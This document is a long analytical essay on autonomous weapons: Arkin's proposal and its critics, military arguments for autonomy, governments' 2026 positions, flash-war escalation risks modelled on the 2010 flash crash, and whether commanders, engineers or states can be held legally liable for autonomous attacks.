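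Champagne and Tonkens describe two parts of Arkin's design. Through a "responsibility advisor", commanders learn what they are taking responsibility for before they send out a robot that can kill. Another component gives the robot a numerical stand-in for guilt, and when the number passes a threshold, the software corrects the robot's behaviour. Champagne and Tonkens object that such limits avoid Sparrow's puzzle about a machine that really chooses its own ends, but that is an advantage for an army buying weapons.

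If Arkin is right, a ban could lead to more deaths. Filler argues, about military AI in general, that a commander who rejects a more precise system in favour of a familiar but less discriminating one accepts avoidable deaths to feel morally safe. Schieman calls Arkin's claim a serious empirical question, and several things would have to be true for Arkin to be right.

The robot would have to recognise the facts on which the law depends, including whether a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, even in smoke, at night and against an enemy trying to fool it. Filler gives the example of software that learned in cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, it would also flag farmers who did the same things for ordinary reasons, and a robot free of anger would keep making that mistake. Proportionality is harder still, because software can estimate how many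 people a bomb will kill, but somebody has to decide whether that is too many.

The evidence would also have to cover enough cases. Suppose soldiers attack unlawfully in one of every thousand engagements of a certain kind. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot does better, testers would need about 3,000 engagements with no unlawful attacks, in conditions resembling the war where the army plans to use the robot. A fair test would also compare the robot with soldiers who have the same sensors and software, because an army could buy those and still require human approval.

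Arkin's claim that robots would obey IHL better than soldiers is plausible for crimes of panic and revenge, but it remains unproven in general. Many atrocities begin with an order. A soldier may refuse to fire on a village, while a robot will hold fire only if someone has programmed it to and nobody has removed that code. A machine that doesn't feel panic or anger also doesn't feel pity, and a government that wants to commit a massacre would have less trouble getting it carried out.

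### Why armies say they need autonomy

The most convincing practical reason militaries have for wanting autonomous weapons is the speed of incoming missiles. Because the earth is curved, a ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is roughly 28 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about a minute and a half at 300 metres per second, or in less than half a minute at three times the speed of sound. The ship's interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile. A crew that had to discuss each shot would probably fire too late to save the ship.

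A mass attack creates the same problem even when the weapons are slower. If a hundred drones arrive over five minutes, an officer who must approve every shot has three seconds for each. The defender can add more officers, but each needs a clear picture of the attack and a working connection to a gun, while the attacker only needs more cheap drones.

A remotely piloted drone uses radio to send video to its pilot and receive commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. A drone that loses its link just before impact is wasted unless onboard software can finish the attack. Even without jamming, a radio link can reveal where the drone or its pilot is.

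These reasons justify different kinds of weapon. Missile speed and mass attack justify automatic defences that fire at missiles and drones, which the ICRC's proposed treaty would still permit. Jamming justifies software that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has already picked, which does not by itself make the drone an autonomous weapon. A pilot can also avoid radio jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Necessity supports the disputed weapons only when an army wants to send them beyond any communications link to find targets by themselves, especially human targets. An army losing ground in a heavily jammed area may want to do this. But military advantage does not make an attack lawful, nor does the need for a weapon show that existing law controls it well enough.

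Filler writes that competition with China leads American planners to treat speed as necessary for survival, and he fears that the military will use systems before it understands their limits.

### Wars widen by choice

Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that armies will be able to delegate leaders' decisions to machines to the extent that fears of a flash war assume. He describes current AI as a way of making predictions, which are useful only with good data and clear judgement about what to do with them. A weather program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet. Companies have plenty of data and fairly stable goals, whereas wars are rare, each differs from the last, enemies deceive each other, and governments disagree internally about what they are fighting for.

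Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war, and that the enemy could change its missiles' characteristics on the day of battle. Engineers had repaired other military software in the field, sometimes by flying programmers out to ships, but a nuclear attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

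Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best where armies already have stable routines, such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. He thinks that wholly autonomous robot armies may be impossible. When a war widens, he expects that people will have chosen to widen it. Destroying an enemy's robots does not show how much suffering the enemy will endure before it gives up. An opponent who wants to find out may attack civilians, open another front or prolong the war. These are political decisions, and a rule about how robots select targets would not prevent them.

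One weakness of this argument is that governments can deploy systems that do not work well. Lindsay himself says that defence contractors and military services have incentives to exaggerate what AI can do. If Parnas was right that nobody can properly test such software before a war, that is a reason to worry about connecting it to weapons during a crisis. Intelligence analysis, which sounds safe, also includes systems like Lavender, whose output can lead directly to a strike.

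Two narrow systems, each guarding its own stretch of sea, might be enough to start a flash war if they exchange fire and leaders feel they have to respond. Lindsay calls catastrophic escalation from excessively fast decisions an important concern, but he says little about how it might happen. He gives good reasons to doubt that machines will run a whole war, but much weaker reasons to dismiss a short clash between them, which researchers have tried to study with war games. He also expects automation to bring longer conflicts and more suffering for civilians.

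### What governments said in 2026

The governments that resist or delay new binding law differ in their positions. Russia, the United States, India and Israel spoke at a meeting in September 2026, the week after the Geneva experts adopted their report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript, records the meeting.

Russia came closest to the view that existing law is enough. It said IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that the weapons have large advantages that can reduce harm, but its statement gave no evidence for this. Russia accepted that human control is important for obeying IHL but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It was willing to continue discussions in the expert group.

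Türkiye had put its position on record just before the experts adopted their report, according to another United Nations transcript. It said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. It reads the report's statements that states "must" do something as reminders of duties each state already has. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on targeting. It also denied that the references to control and human judgement create new standards or require people to control a weapon directly at every moment.

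In its September statement, the United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, to work out how existing IHL applies and what measures would help states comply. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about their own practice. The statement did not reject a binding instrument, although news reports list the United States among the opponents. The US programme is more demanding than Russia's, but it could also postpone negotiations for years.

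India called the agreed text a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted enough time to deliberate further, including on how states carry out the agreed principles at home. Its main concerns were that new rules might hinder legitimate research, stigmatise the technology or fail to take account of states' different security situations. Israel said least. It stressed that the report does not prejudge the legal nature of what was agreed, and it offered to continue the discussion, but it did not say whether it thought existing law was sufficient.

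Singapore hopes for binding rules eventually, but it gave a practical reason to wait. It said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. A government could accept every argument about accountability gaps and still agree with Singapore on this. The Review Conference's two-year mandate is closer to what India and the United States had requested than to the negotiations that Austria and Brazil demanded at the same September meeting. It also leaves open the possibility of a binding instrument, which Türkiye wanted to rule out.

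## The case that the greatest danger is machines reacting to machines

Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with munitions that seek out and attack radars. No civilians are nearby, the munitions hit only military equipment, and everyone knows which officer on each side is accountable for launching them. One munition destroys a radar that it has wrongly matched to its target profile. The other navy's munitions respond automatically, and within minutes both fleets have lost much of their radar and are at war. Arguments about who is to blame for civilian deaths hardly apply to this case.

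Strategic stability has failed here. The term roughly means that rivals have no strong reason to attack quickly in a crisis or to keep building new weapons against each other. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that a code of conduct based on IHL and national weapons reviews would do nothing to protect it. Scharre has made a similar case for years, and *Preventing a flash war*, which an American army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader wrote for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, makes one too. All three draw on the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market.

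### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated. Their final findings are dated 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the official timeline in *The Flash Crash* and add their own study of the trading records.

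The trouble began in the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and is traded only electronically. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

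High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts. Ordinary investors bought some too, as did firms that sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. High-frequency traders do not want to hold contracts for long, so they resold them, often to each other. All this trading raised the volume, and the fund's program set its pace by volume alone. If volume doubled from 30,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program would sell 5,400 a minute instead of 2,700, even if no new buyer had appeared.

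By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1 per cent. Buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that second the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

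The exchange had written a rule in advance, and its software stopped the fall by applying that rule to every trader at the same moment, without anyone intervening.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency trading algorithms the "primary drivers" of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of each trade and account, found that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by quickly buying the last contracts at each price and by selling their own holdings as buyers disappeared. Their account is better supported. The crash started with a large human decision and a badly limited program, and machines then amplified it. The nearest military parallel is therefore a commander who orders a big automated attack with careless limits, rather than two peaceful forces whose machines suddenly start shooting.

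Altmann and Sauer give another example, in which machines acted almost entirely on their own. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. This took weeks, and either seller could have stepped in at any time, but one did so only after the price had become absurd. Interactions between machines can get out of control even when they are slow, if nobody is monitoring them.

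### From trades to shots

The same mechanism requires two armed forces whose sensors can trigger their weapons automatically. One side fires, the other side's sensors detect the shot and its weapons fire back, and the first side's sensors detect the return fire.

A toy model shows how much escalation depends on a few numbers. The values here are invented, and nobody has measured them for real forces. Suppose each reply is 1.2 times as large as the attack it answers, each exchange takes 2 seconds, and a person needs 60 seconds to intervene. Thirty exchanges take place before the person acts, and by then the response has grown to about 237 times its original size (1.2^30). If each reply is instead 0.9 times as large as the attack it answers, the response shrinks to about 4 per cent of its original size in the same minute.

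The table gives the size of the response after one minute, as a multiple of the first attack.

| Time per exchange | Each reply 0.9 times the last | Each reply 1.1 times the last | Each reply 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.04 | 17 | 237 |
| 10 seconds | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 60 seconds | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The multiplier covers everything that makes a reply larger or smaller than what provoked it. It goes up if the software releases two munitions for every one it detects, if neighbouring units join in, or if a reply hits something the enemy values more. It goes down if weapons miss or run out, or if units are ordered to answer with less. An automatic gun that shoots only at incoming missiles has a multiplier of about zero, because it destroys nothing on the enemy's side that would provoke a reply. A system that automatically fires back at the source of a shot can provoke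 one. Altmann and Sauer point out that some advanced systems already fire back in this way, which blurs the line between defence and attack.

The two seconds cover detection, the software's decision, the weapon's flight and the enemy's detection of the result. This is plausible for drones already close together, or for jamming and cyberattacks, but far too short for most missiles. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes 100 seconds to fly 30 kilometres, so someone who can act within a minute could intervene before the first reply landed. The flash-war argument is therefore strongest for forces that are close together.

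The sixty seconds are the time a person needs to notice what is happening, work out that it is a mistake, decide to stop and get the order to the weapons. A jammer could prevent the order from reaching them.

The growth in the model cannot continue for long. Unlike traders, who can pass the same contract back and forth all afternoon, an army can fire each missile only once. If one side has 50 drones in the area, it cannot launch 237, whatever the multiplier. The model shows how quickly two forces could use up the weapons they have within reach of each other, but not what their governments would do afterwards.

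### What could set it off

Cold War early-warning systems mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for an attack, and once gave a false alarm because someone had accidentally fed in training tapes. Altmann and Sauer note that each time, people double-checked and held back, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. They had time because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. A swarm waiting close to an enemy swarm would have a fraction of a second to react to what might be a rocket flame or sunlight glinting on metal.

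Large numbers make such errors more frequent. If one drone raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, a swarm of 1,000 will average one every 100 hours, or about every four days. The designers could require two drones to detect the same threat before either fires, which helps a great deal when their errors are independent. But drones of the same model run the same software, and their sensors are exposed to the same sunlight, so they may well make the same mistake at the same time.

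Someone could also produce the alarm on purpose. Defense One (2015) lists spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) and hacking among the ways an autonomous system can fail, and warns that testers can protect it only against risks they know about. An intruder who changes such a system's high-level orders can leave it to carry them out by itself. A third country or an armed group outside the crisis could use this inexpensive method to try to make two rivals fight.

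Some incidents are impossible to interpret as they happen. If a patrol drone vanishes over disputed water, it may have crashed, lost its signal or been hit by a missile. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that commanders can give people vague instructions, such as to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. A programmer has to turn those instructions into a definite rule, perhaps that losing two drones within a minute counts as an attack. The rule will be wrong in some crisis the programmer did not imagine. Scharre thinks adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban missile crisis would have made it more brittle. He admits that he is being conservative, and that AI systems may come to understand the consequences of their actions better than he expects.

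When two swarms meet, neither army can know in advance how they will interact, because each keeps its software secret and will probably change it before a war. An army can test its swarm against a copy of itself or a guess at the enemy's. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the outcome would be unpredictable and could turn a crisis into a war. Some pairs of programs would settle down rather than escalate, as trading algorithms do on most days. The argument shows only that nobody could be sure beforehand whether a particular pair would escalate.

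Perhaps the most dangerous trigger is the fear of losing a force by waiting. If a swarm can destroy another swarm in seconds, whoever fires second may have nothing left to fire. Suppose a commander sees a possible attack and thinks a needless war would be nine times as bad as losing the swarm. If firing first would save the swarm, it makes sense only when the commander is more than 90 per cent sure that the attack is real. Software built only to win the engagement would count wasted munitions as the only loss from a mistake. If those munitions are worth a ninth of the swarm, the software will fire once the chance of an attack passes 10 per cent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that such a system, built to win battles, may treat escalation as the best move and start a wider war that nobody wanted. The centre compares the system's choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each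 player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the other side knows about the 10 per cent threshold, it also has more reason to fire early.

Altmann and Sauer add that autonomous swarms would make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting, since the attacker risks no soldiers and the drones may be cheap and hard to stop. They worry most about nuclear-armed states. Small drones could damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend, and having such drones would make the other side nervous even if there were no plan to use them this way. They also accept that the spiral needs two sides with such weapons. A swarm might do terrible things to an enemy that has none, but it would not set off a chain of automatic replies.

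### The race in speed

Governments might allow automatic replies despite the risks because they fear that a rival's machines will be faster. Scharre (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, quotes Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-highest official, who raised this concern in May 2016. Work imagined rivals who "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people decide. If the Terminators were faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

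Two months earlier, according to Altmann and Sauer, Work had said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, and would delegate authority to them only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a less scrupulous competitor might force the United States to reconsider. Each side can therefore end up taking people out of the decision, even if it would prefer to keep them in charge, because it fears that the other side will do so first.

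A radio link to a human operator can add seconds of delay, and the operator's thinking can add minutes. An army that removes both delays gains an advantage over one that doesn't. The advantage may not last, because rivals can copy or steal software far more easily than they can build a new aircraft. Once both sides are fast, neither has an advantage, and both have lost the time to reconsider. Paul Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) reports that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre expects any such change to take decades and to spread from the air and missile defences that already work this way.

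Work's question assumes that a fast bad decision beats a slow good one. That is often true for a trader racing for the last contract at a price, or a gun crew with a missile seconds away, but much less true for most of a war. An army that quickly attacks the wrong ships has wasted its missiles and perhaps made a new enemy, and the Pentagon warns in its own doctrine that hurried targeting carries more risk. Scharre himself says that armies can choose how to use automation, and that finding the best use for a technology usually matters more than having it first. The pressure to remove people from decisions is real in missile defence, electronic warfare and close combat between swarms. Elsewhere the case for a race in speed is weaker, though generals who believe in it could still start one.

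### When only one side has a veto

Keeping a person in the loop, the usual reassurance, may only delay escalation unless there is some way to halt the machines on all sides, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

In the toy model, suppose that one side's officer takes 60 seconds to approve each reply, while the other side answers automatically in 2 seconds. The response then grows by only a fifth in the first minute, instead of multiplying by 237. But if the officer keeps approving replies, the two sides complete 18 exchanges within ten minutes, and the response multiplies by about 27. Requiring approval slows the escalation, which helps only if someone uses the extra time.

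An officer who refuses to fire back ends the chain of replies, because the other side's machines have nothing new to react to. This is a better result than the centre's warning suggests, and it holds even if only one side has kept a person in charge. It fails if the other side's weapons are carrying out an attack that does not depend on provocation. The officer cannot easily tell whether the machines are only reacting or a real offensive is under way, and holding fire may prevent a war in the first case but lose the fleet in the second.

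The centre's more persuasive worry is how the officer will act under pressure. The centre imagines a commander whose AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland to Lithuania, and offers several responses. The commander has minutes to decide, cannot check the warning and will probably choose one of the options on the screen. People can also make a spiral worse. During the 2010 flash crash, some investors saw prices falling and sold, which pushed prices down further.

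### How far the comparison with markets holds

A war lacks most of what limited the damage from the flash crash. Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop all of them with one rule. The exchanges later cancelled many of the worst share trades, but no government can undo the sinking of a ship. Falling prices also attract buyers, so a five-second pause in trading gave them a chance to return. A pause in fighting might give leaders time to telephone each other, but both sides could also use it to reload.

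The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law admits that armies have no central authority to stop them, and proposes a treaty to create a substitute. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and weapon types. If the measure rose too quickly, every autonomous weapon and decision-support system would pause or scale back its attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

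The centre also acknowledges that an aggressor could take what it wants while staying just below the plan's threshold. It answers that the measure could include subtler forms of aggression, and that losing a skirmish is better than starting a large war. The second answer is not very reassuring for a small country, which could lose its capital in a skirmish. Someone would also have to calculate the measure from data that each side would rather hide or falsify. A stock exchange does not have this problem, because every order passes through it. An attacker might also trigger the pause deliberately once its own troops were in place.

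Markets also leave better records. Investigators could put the trades in the May 2010 flash crash in order within each second and match them to accounts, yet specialists still disagree about the cause. After a flash war, each government would have its own account of who fired first and strong reasons to keep its logs secret. An accountability gap could then open between states as well as between a commander and a victim's family. If nobody can establish whose machine started the fighting, neither state will accept that it owes the other compensation or an apology.

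In other ways, though, war is easier to control than trading. A high-frequency trading firm makes money only while its computers are connected to the market. Armies spend most of their time not firing, and nothing obliges them to connect a sensor to a weapon. They can let software raise an alarm but require a person to release any weapon that would hit the other side's forces. They can keep swarms far enough apart that an exchange of fire takes minutes. They can also limit how many munitions a system may fire before it must wait for orders. The mutual fund could have protected itself similarly by setting a minimum price. None of these steps needs the enemy's consent, although an army that takes them alone risks being slower.

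Defense One (2015), in a separate article from the one on spoofing, recommends that armies weigh this trade-off openly, including the value of a person as a "human circuit breaker". It also claims that autonomous weapons have great potential to make rivals more secure. That could be true of defences that destroy only incoming missiles, since a state that can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one. Most of the benefit of automatic speed can therefore come from weapons that add little to a spiral. The hard cases are automatic systems that strike back at launchers, ships and aircraft with people on board.

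People who make this case disagree about the remedy. Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on deploying or using weapons that remove life-and-death decisions from human control. They also considered a narrower agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms from meeting and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets, but doubted that any state with such weapons would give up so much. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer again argued that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. Scharre wants people to keep control of escalation but thinks autonomous weapons may be acceptable in some settings, and says he does not know how anyone would limit the speed of war. He was still warning about handing targeting over to machines in August 2026, when CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026) announced his CNN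 interview.

Nobody has yet documented a flash war, so the case rests on the behaviour of markets, Cold War false alarms and reasoning about incentives. These show that a spiral could happen between two automated forces that are close together and free to attack each other's people and ships, but they don't show how likely one is. The forces would probably use up the weapons they had nearby within minutes. Leaders would then have to decide whether to keep fighting, with dead sailors to answer for and no agreed account of how the shooting began.

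## Whether courts can hold anyone liable for an autonomous attack

Suppose a commander loads a loitering munition with a target profile for trucks that carry rocket launchers. She releases it for two hours over a district where armies are fighting and civilians still use the roads. After 70 minutes the munition dives onto an ambulance with a stretcher and oxygen cylinders strapped to its roof, and kills the driver, a nurse and two patients. The munition had passed its legal review, no launcher was nearby, and nobody was watching when it struck.

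A pilot who knowingly destroyed a working ambulance would be a war criminal, but in this case nobody did it knowingly. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that in most such cases everyone involved would escape both criminal and civil liability. Whether that is right depends on whether the defendant is the commander, her superiors, the engineers or the state.

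### The commander

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes under a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. A conviction requires both a criminal act and a guilty mind, or mens rea. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, cites fellow lawyer Paola Gaeta's view that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the commander's own act (Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*). Most of the dispute, though, is about mens rea.

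Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) explains that people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the judges took this awareness to mean "virtual certainty". They also held that people commit the war crime of attacking civilians only if they intend civilians to be the object of the attack. For murder, a prosecutor can instead prove that the accused was aware that people would die and knew the facts that made them civilians.

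Under these rules the commander is innocent, because she meant to destroy rocket launchers and was not certain that the munition would hit anything else. She would be guilty if she had loaded a target profile for ambulances. McDougall also sees a good chance of a murder conviction if she knew that the munition could not reliably tell civilians from fighters and sent it over crowded roads anyway. The same is true if a commander learns that a software error is making the munition attack indiscriminately and keeps launching it.

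Most real cases would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes 2 per cent of large civilian vehicles for launchers, and the commander expects three such vehicles in the district. The chance that it hits at least one is about 6 per cent, far below virtual certainty. If she launches fifty such missions and the errors are independent, that chance rises to about 95 per cent across the campaign. She is then nearly certain that the campaign will hit a civilian vehicle, but not that any particular launch will. No court has decided whether a prosecutor may add launches together in this way.

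Recklessness would be easier to prove. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Many civil-law countries have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) compares the 1977 Additional Protocol I with the Rome Statute. Lawyers have read the word "wilfully" in the Protocol to include recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness, and lawyers disagree about whether it leaves room for *dolus eventualis*. A national court that applies the Protocol's standard could therefore convict a commander whom the ICC would have to acquit.

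A lower standard would still not catch everyone. Bo concluded in an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), that in most cases where people and machines share targeting, even *dolus eventualis* would not be enough for a conviction, because the machine's part changes what the people are aware of. Lawyers also disagree about whether a reckless person must foresee the specific kind of harm or only a general category of harm, according to work by the legal scholar Neha Jain that Danaher summarises in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017). The general test could make nearly all commanders reckless, because every commander foresees that a weapon might kill civilians. Courts using the specific test would convict almost nobody, since hardly any commander would foresee that oxygen cylinders on a roof might look like rocket tubes.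 An officer may also regard a 6 per cent risk as normal in war when a civilian judge would not.

Bo (2022) argues that attacks by autonomous weapons seem more likely to be indiscriminate, striking soldiers and civilians without distinction, than to be aimed at civilians. IHL prohibits both, but neither treaty makes an indiscriminate attack a war crime on the ground that it breaches the duty of distinction. International judges have responded by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. This is hard to justify because a person who fails to aim properly does not have the same intention as a person who aims at civilians.

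The other problem is failure to act, as when an operator watching the munition's video sees the ambulance and does not press the abort button. Most national legal systems can punish people for harm they had a duty to prevent, and Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. But the drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general rule of this kind, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. Even where the rule exists, the operator is liable only if they were able to act. McDougall points out that these weapons may work too fast for a person to intervene, and that the operator may have no other information to judge by.

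IHL may forbid launching an unpredictable weapon even where no international court could convict the commander, because, as Bo (2022) notes, neither treaty makes failure to take precautions a war crime in itself. This weakens the common reply that such a launch is already an offence. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general whom McDougall quotes, calls it "a punishable breach" to deploy a weapon that is expected to attack unforeseeably. McDougall adds that an army might test a weapon thoroughly, deploy it lawfully and still see it do something unexpected, because no software test covers every situation.

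A weapon's unpredictability could even help a commander who wanted to hit the ambulance escape conviction. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) examines people who deliberately use learning systems to commit crimes. Because Article 30 requires knowledge as well as intent, a prosecutor may have to prove that the accused knew the forbidden result would follow. A defence lawyer could argue that nobody, including the engineers, knew what the system would do. This defence should fail if the commander chose a target profile for ambulances and the weapon followed it. It is more plausible if she released a learning system over a hospital district, hoping it would hit an ambulance.

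National courts can also try soldiers, and for many armies they matter more than the ICC. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the ICC, so it can try their soldiers only in limited circumstances, such as when the crime takes place in a member state. Their own courts can use lower standards. American military law, for example, punishes negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. If the commander had ignored the test report or drawn the search area carelessly, her own army could probably charge her with something if it wanted to.

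### Her superiors

A general who had never heard of this munition might still be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. The doctrine goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission convicted for failing to stop his troops' atrocities. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* explains that under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that the accused was the superior of the people who committed the crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. For a military commander, the knowledge requirement amounts to negligence, which is far easier to prove than the intent Article 30 demands.

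This lower standard would cover a munition only if the munition counted as a subordinate. The main difficulty is that a subordinate has to commit a crime. Human Rights Watch points out that a machine has no guilty mind, so its attack on the ambulance isn't a crime that the superior could have failed to prevent or punish. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, adds that the doctrine is about relationships between individuals, and that controlling a weapon is different from controlling a soldier. A general can order, train, discipline and arrest a soldier, but can only configure a munition or choose not to use it.

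Even if judges overlooked this, they would have to decide what the general should have known. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard and required information that had actually put the commander on notice. "The knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice", they wrote in a passage quoted by Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. Article 28 is broader because it includes what a commander "should have known", so the ICC need not follow Blaškić. But a weapon that acts within seconds may give nobody any warning before the first strike.

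Human Rights Watch worries that an autonomous weapon could keep destroying ambulances, and that no one would have a duty to stop it until someone received an alarming report. The organisation also asks whether a report about one robot would count as notice about every robot of the same model. Such a report should count if the robots run the same software, because another robot would probably make the same mistake in the same conditions. A general who received a clear report about one destroyed ambulance would then have little excuse for failing to prevent a second attack.

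The Jean-Pierre Bemba case makes it harder to convict a distant superior. Bemba led a Congolese militia whose fighters murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The ICC convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018. McDougall says they did so at least partly because he was a remote commander, and that the decision left this area of law unsettled. Although the case did not involve autonomous weapons, a general at a headquarters far from the ambulance could also argue that distance limited what anyone could reasonably expect of a commander.

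Peter Margulies, a law professor whose proposal McDougall discusses, would extend the doctrine to the supervision of machines. Commanders would have to monitor the weapon in real time, review its results frequently and limit its operating time, distance and expected civilian harm. McDougall objects that if a commander did something wrong, a prosecutor could probably charge them as a perpetrator without stretching the doctrine. That objection holds only for deliberate wrongdoing, because Article 28 covers negligence and Article 30 does not. Margulies's rule would therefore make some commanders liable who are not liable under present law, but not those who had supervised the weapon properly.

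Command responsibility applies unchanged when the subordinate is human. If the commander had loaded an ambulance profile on purpose, the officer above her could be liable for failing to stop or punish her.

### The engineers

If an engineer had secretly programmed the munition to attack ambulances, international law could treat this as indirect perpetration, in which one person commits a crime by using another as a tool. Danaher gives the example of a woman who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The engineer would be in the woman's position and the unsuspecting commander in the son's. Zamani reports that Gaeta would extend this idea to cases where the tool is the weapon itself, provided the person behind it had enough control and foresaw the likely result.

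An engineer who was only careless is much harder to convict. McDougall relies on Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who considered whether developers could be guilty of assisting a war crime. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and most developers finish their work before the conflict starts. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the developers acted for the purpose of helping the crime. McDougall adds the more basic obstacle that an engineer cannot be an accomplice if the commander committed no crime. The timing argument is weaker for a company that updates its software every few weeks during a war, but the other two obstacles remain.

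Other lawyers would hold people above the operator responsible. Geoffrey Corn would hold officials liable for buying and fielding a weapon if the review process failed in a foreseeable way, while Jain would hold the commander who authorised its use liable for a gross departure from reasonable care. This seems fairer than prosecuting whoever switched the weapon on, and it might make officials insist on better testing even if prosecutions were rare. But McDougall notes that neither proposal covers a case in which everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed civilians unlawfully. Hin-Yan Liu would cover such cases by making it a crime to introduce these weapons, whatever care anyone took. McDougall replies that this would in effect ban them.

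### The state and the families

An autonomous attack is much easier to link to a state than to any individual. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the conduct of the state. Malik and colleagues point out that lawyers often invoke Article 8 instead, which concerns private groups acting for a state. That article brings in a very demanding test of control from Nicaragua's case against the United States, but the test is unnecessary when a regular army launches the weapon. McDougall adds that a state can commit an internationally wrongful act without intending to.

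Even when conduct is attributed to a state, the state is responsible only if that conduct also broke a legal rule. The state could still claim that its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake violates the duty of distinction. Its defence might be weaker if the legal review was poor or nobody supervised the weapon. Kuwali argues in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* that states may be responsible for such failures.

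Even a good claim may never be heard in court. Victims' families usually depend on their own government to bring it, and after a war that government may prefer to give up such claims in exchange for peace or money. If it does sue, the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

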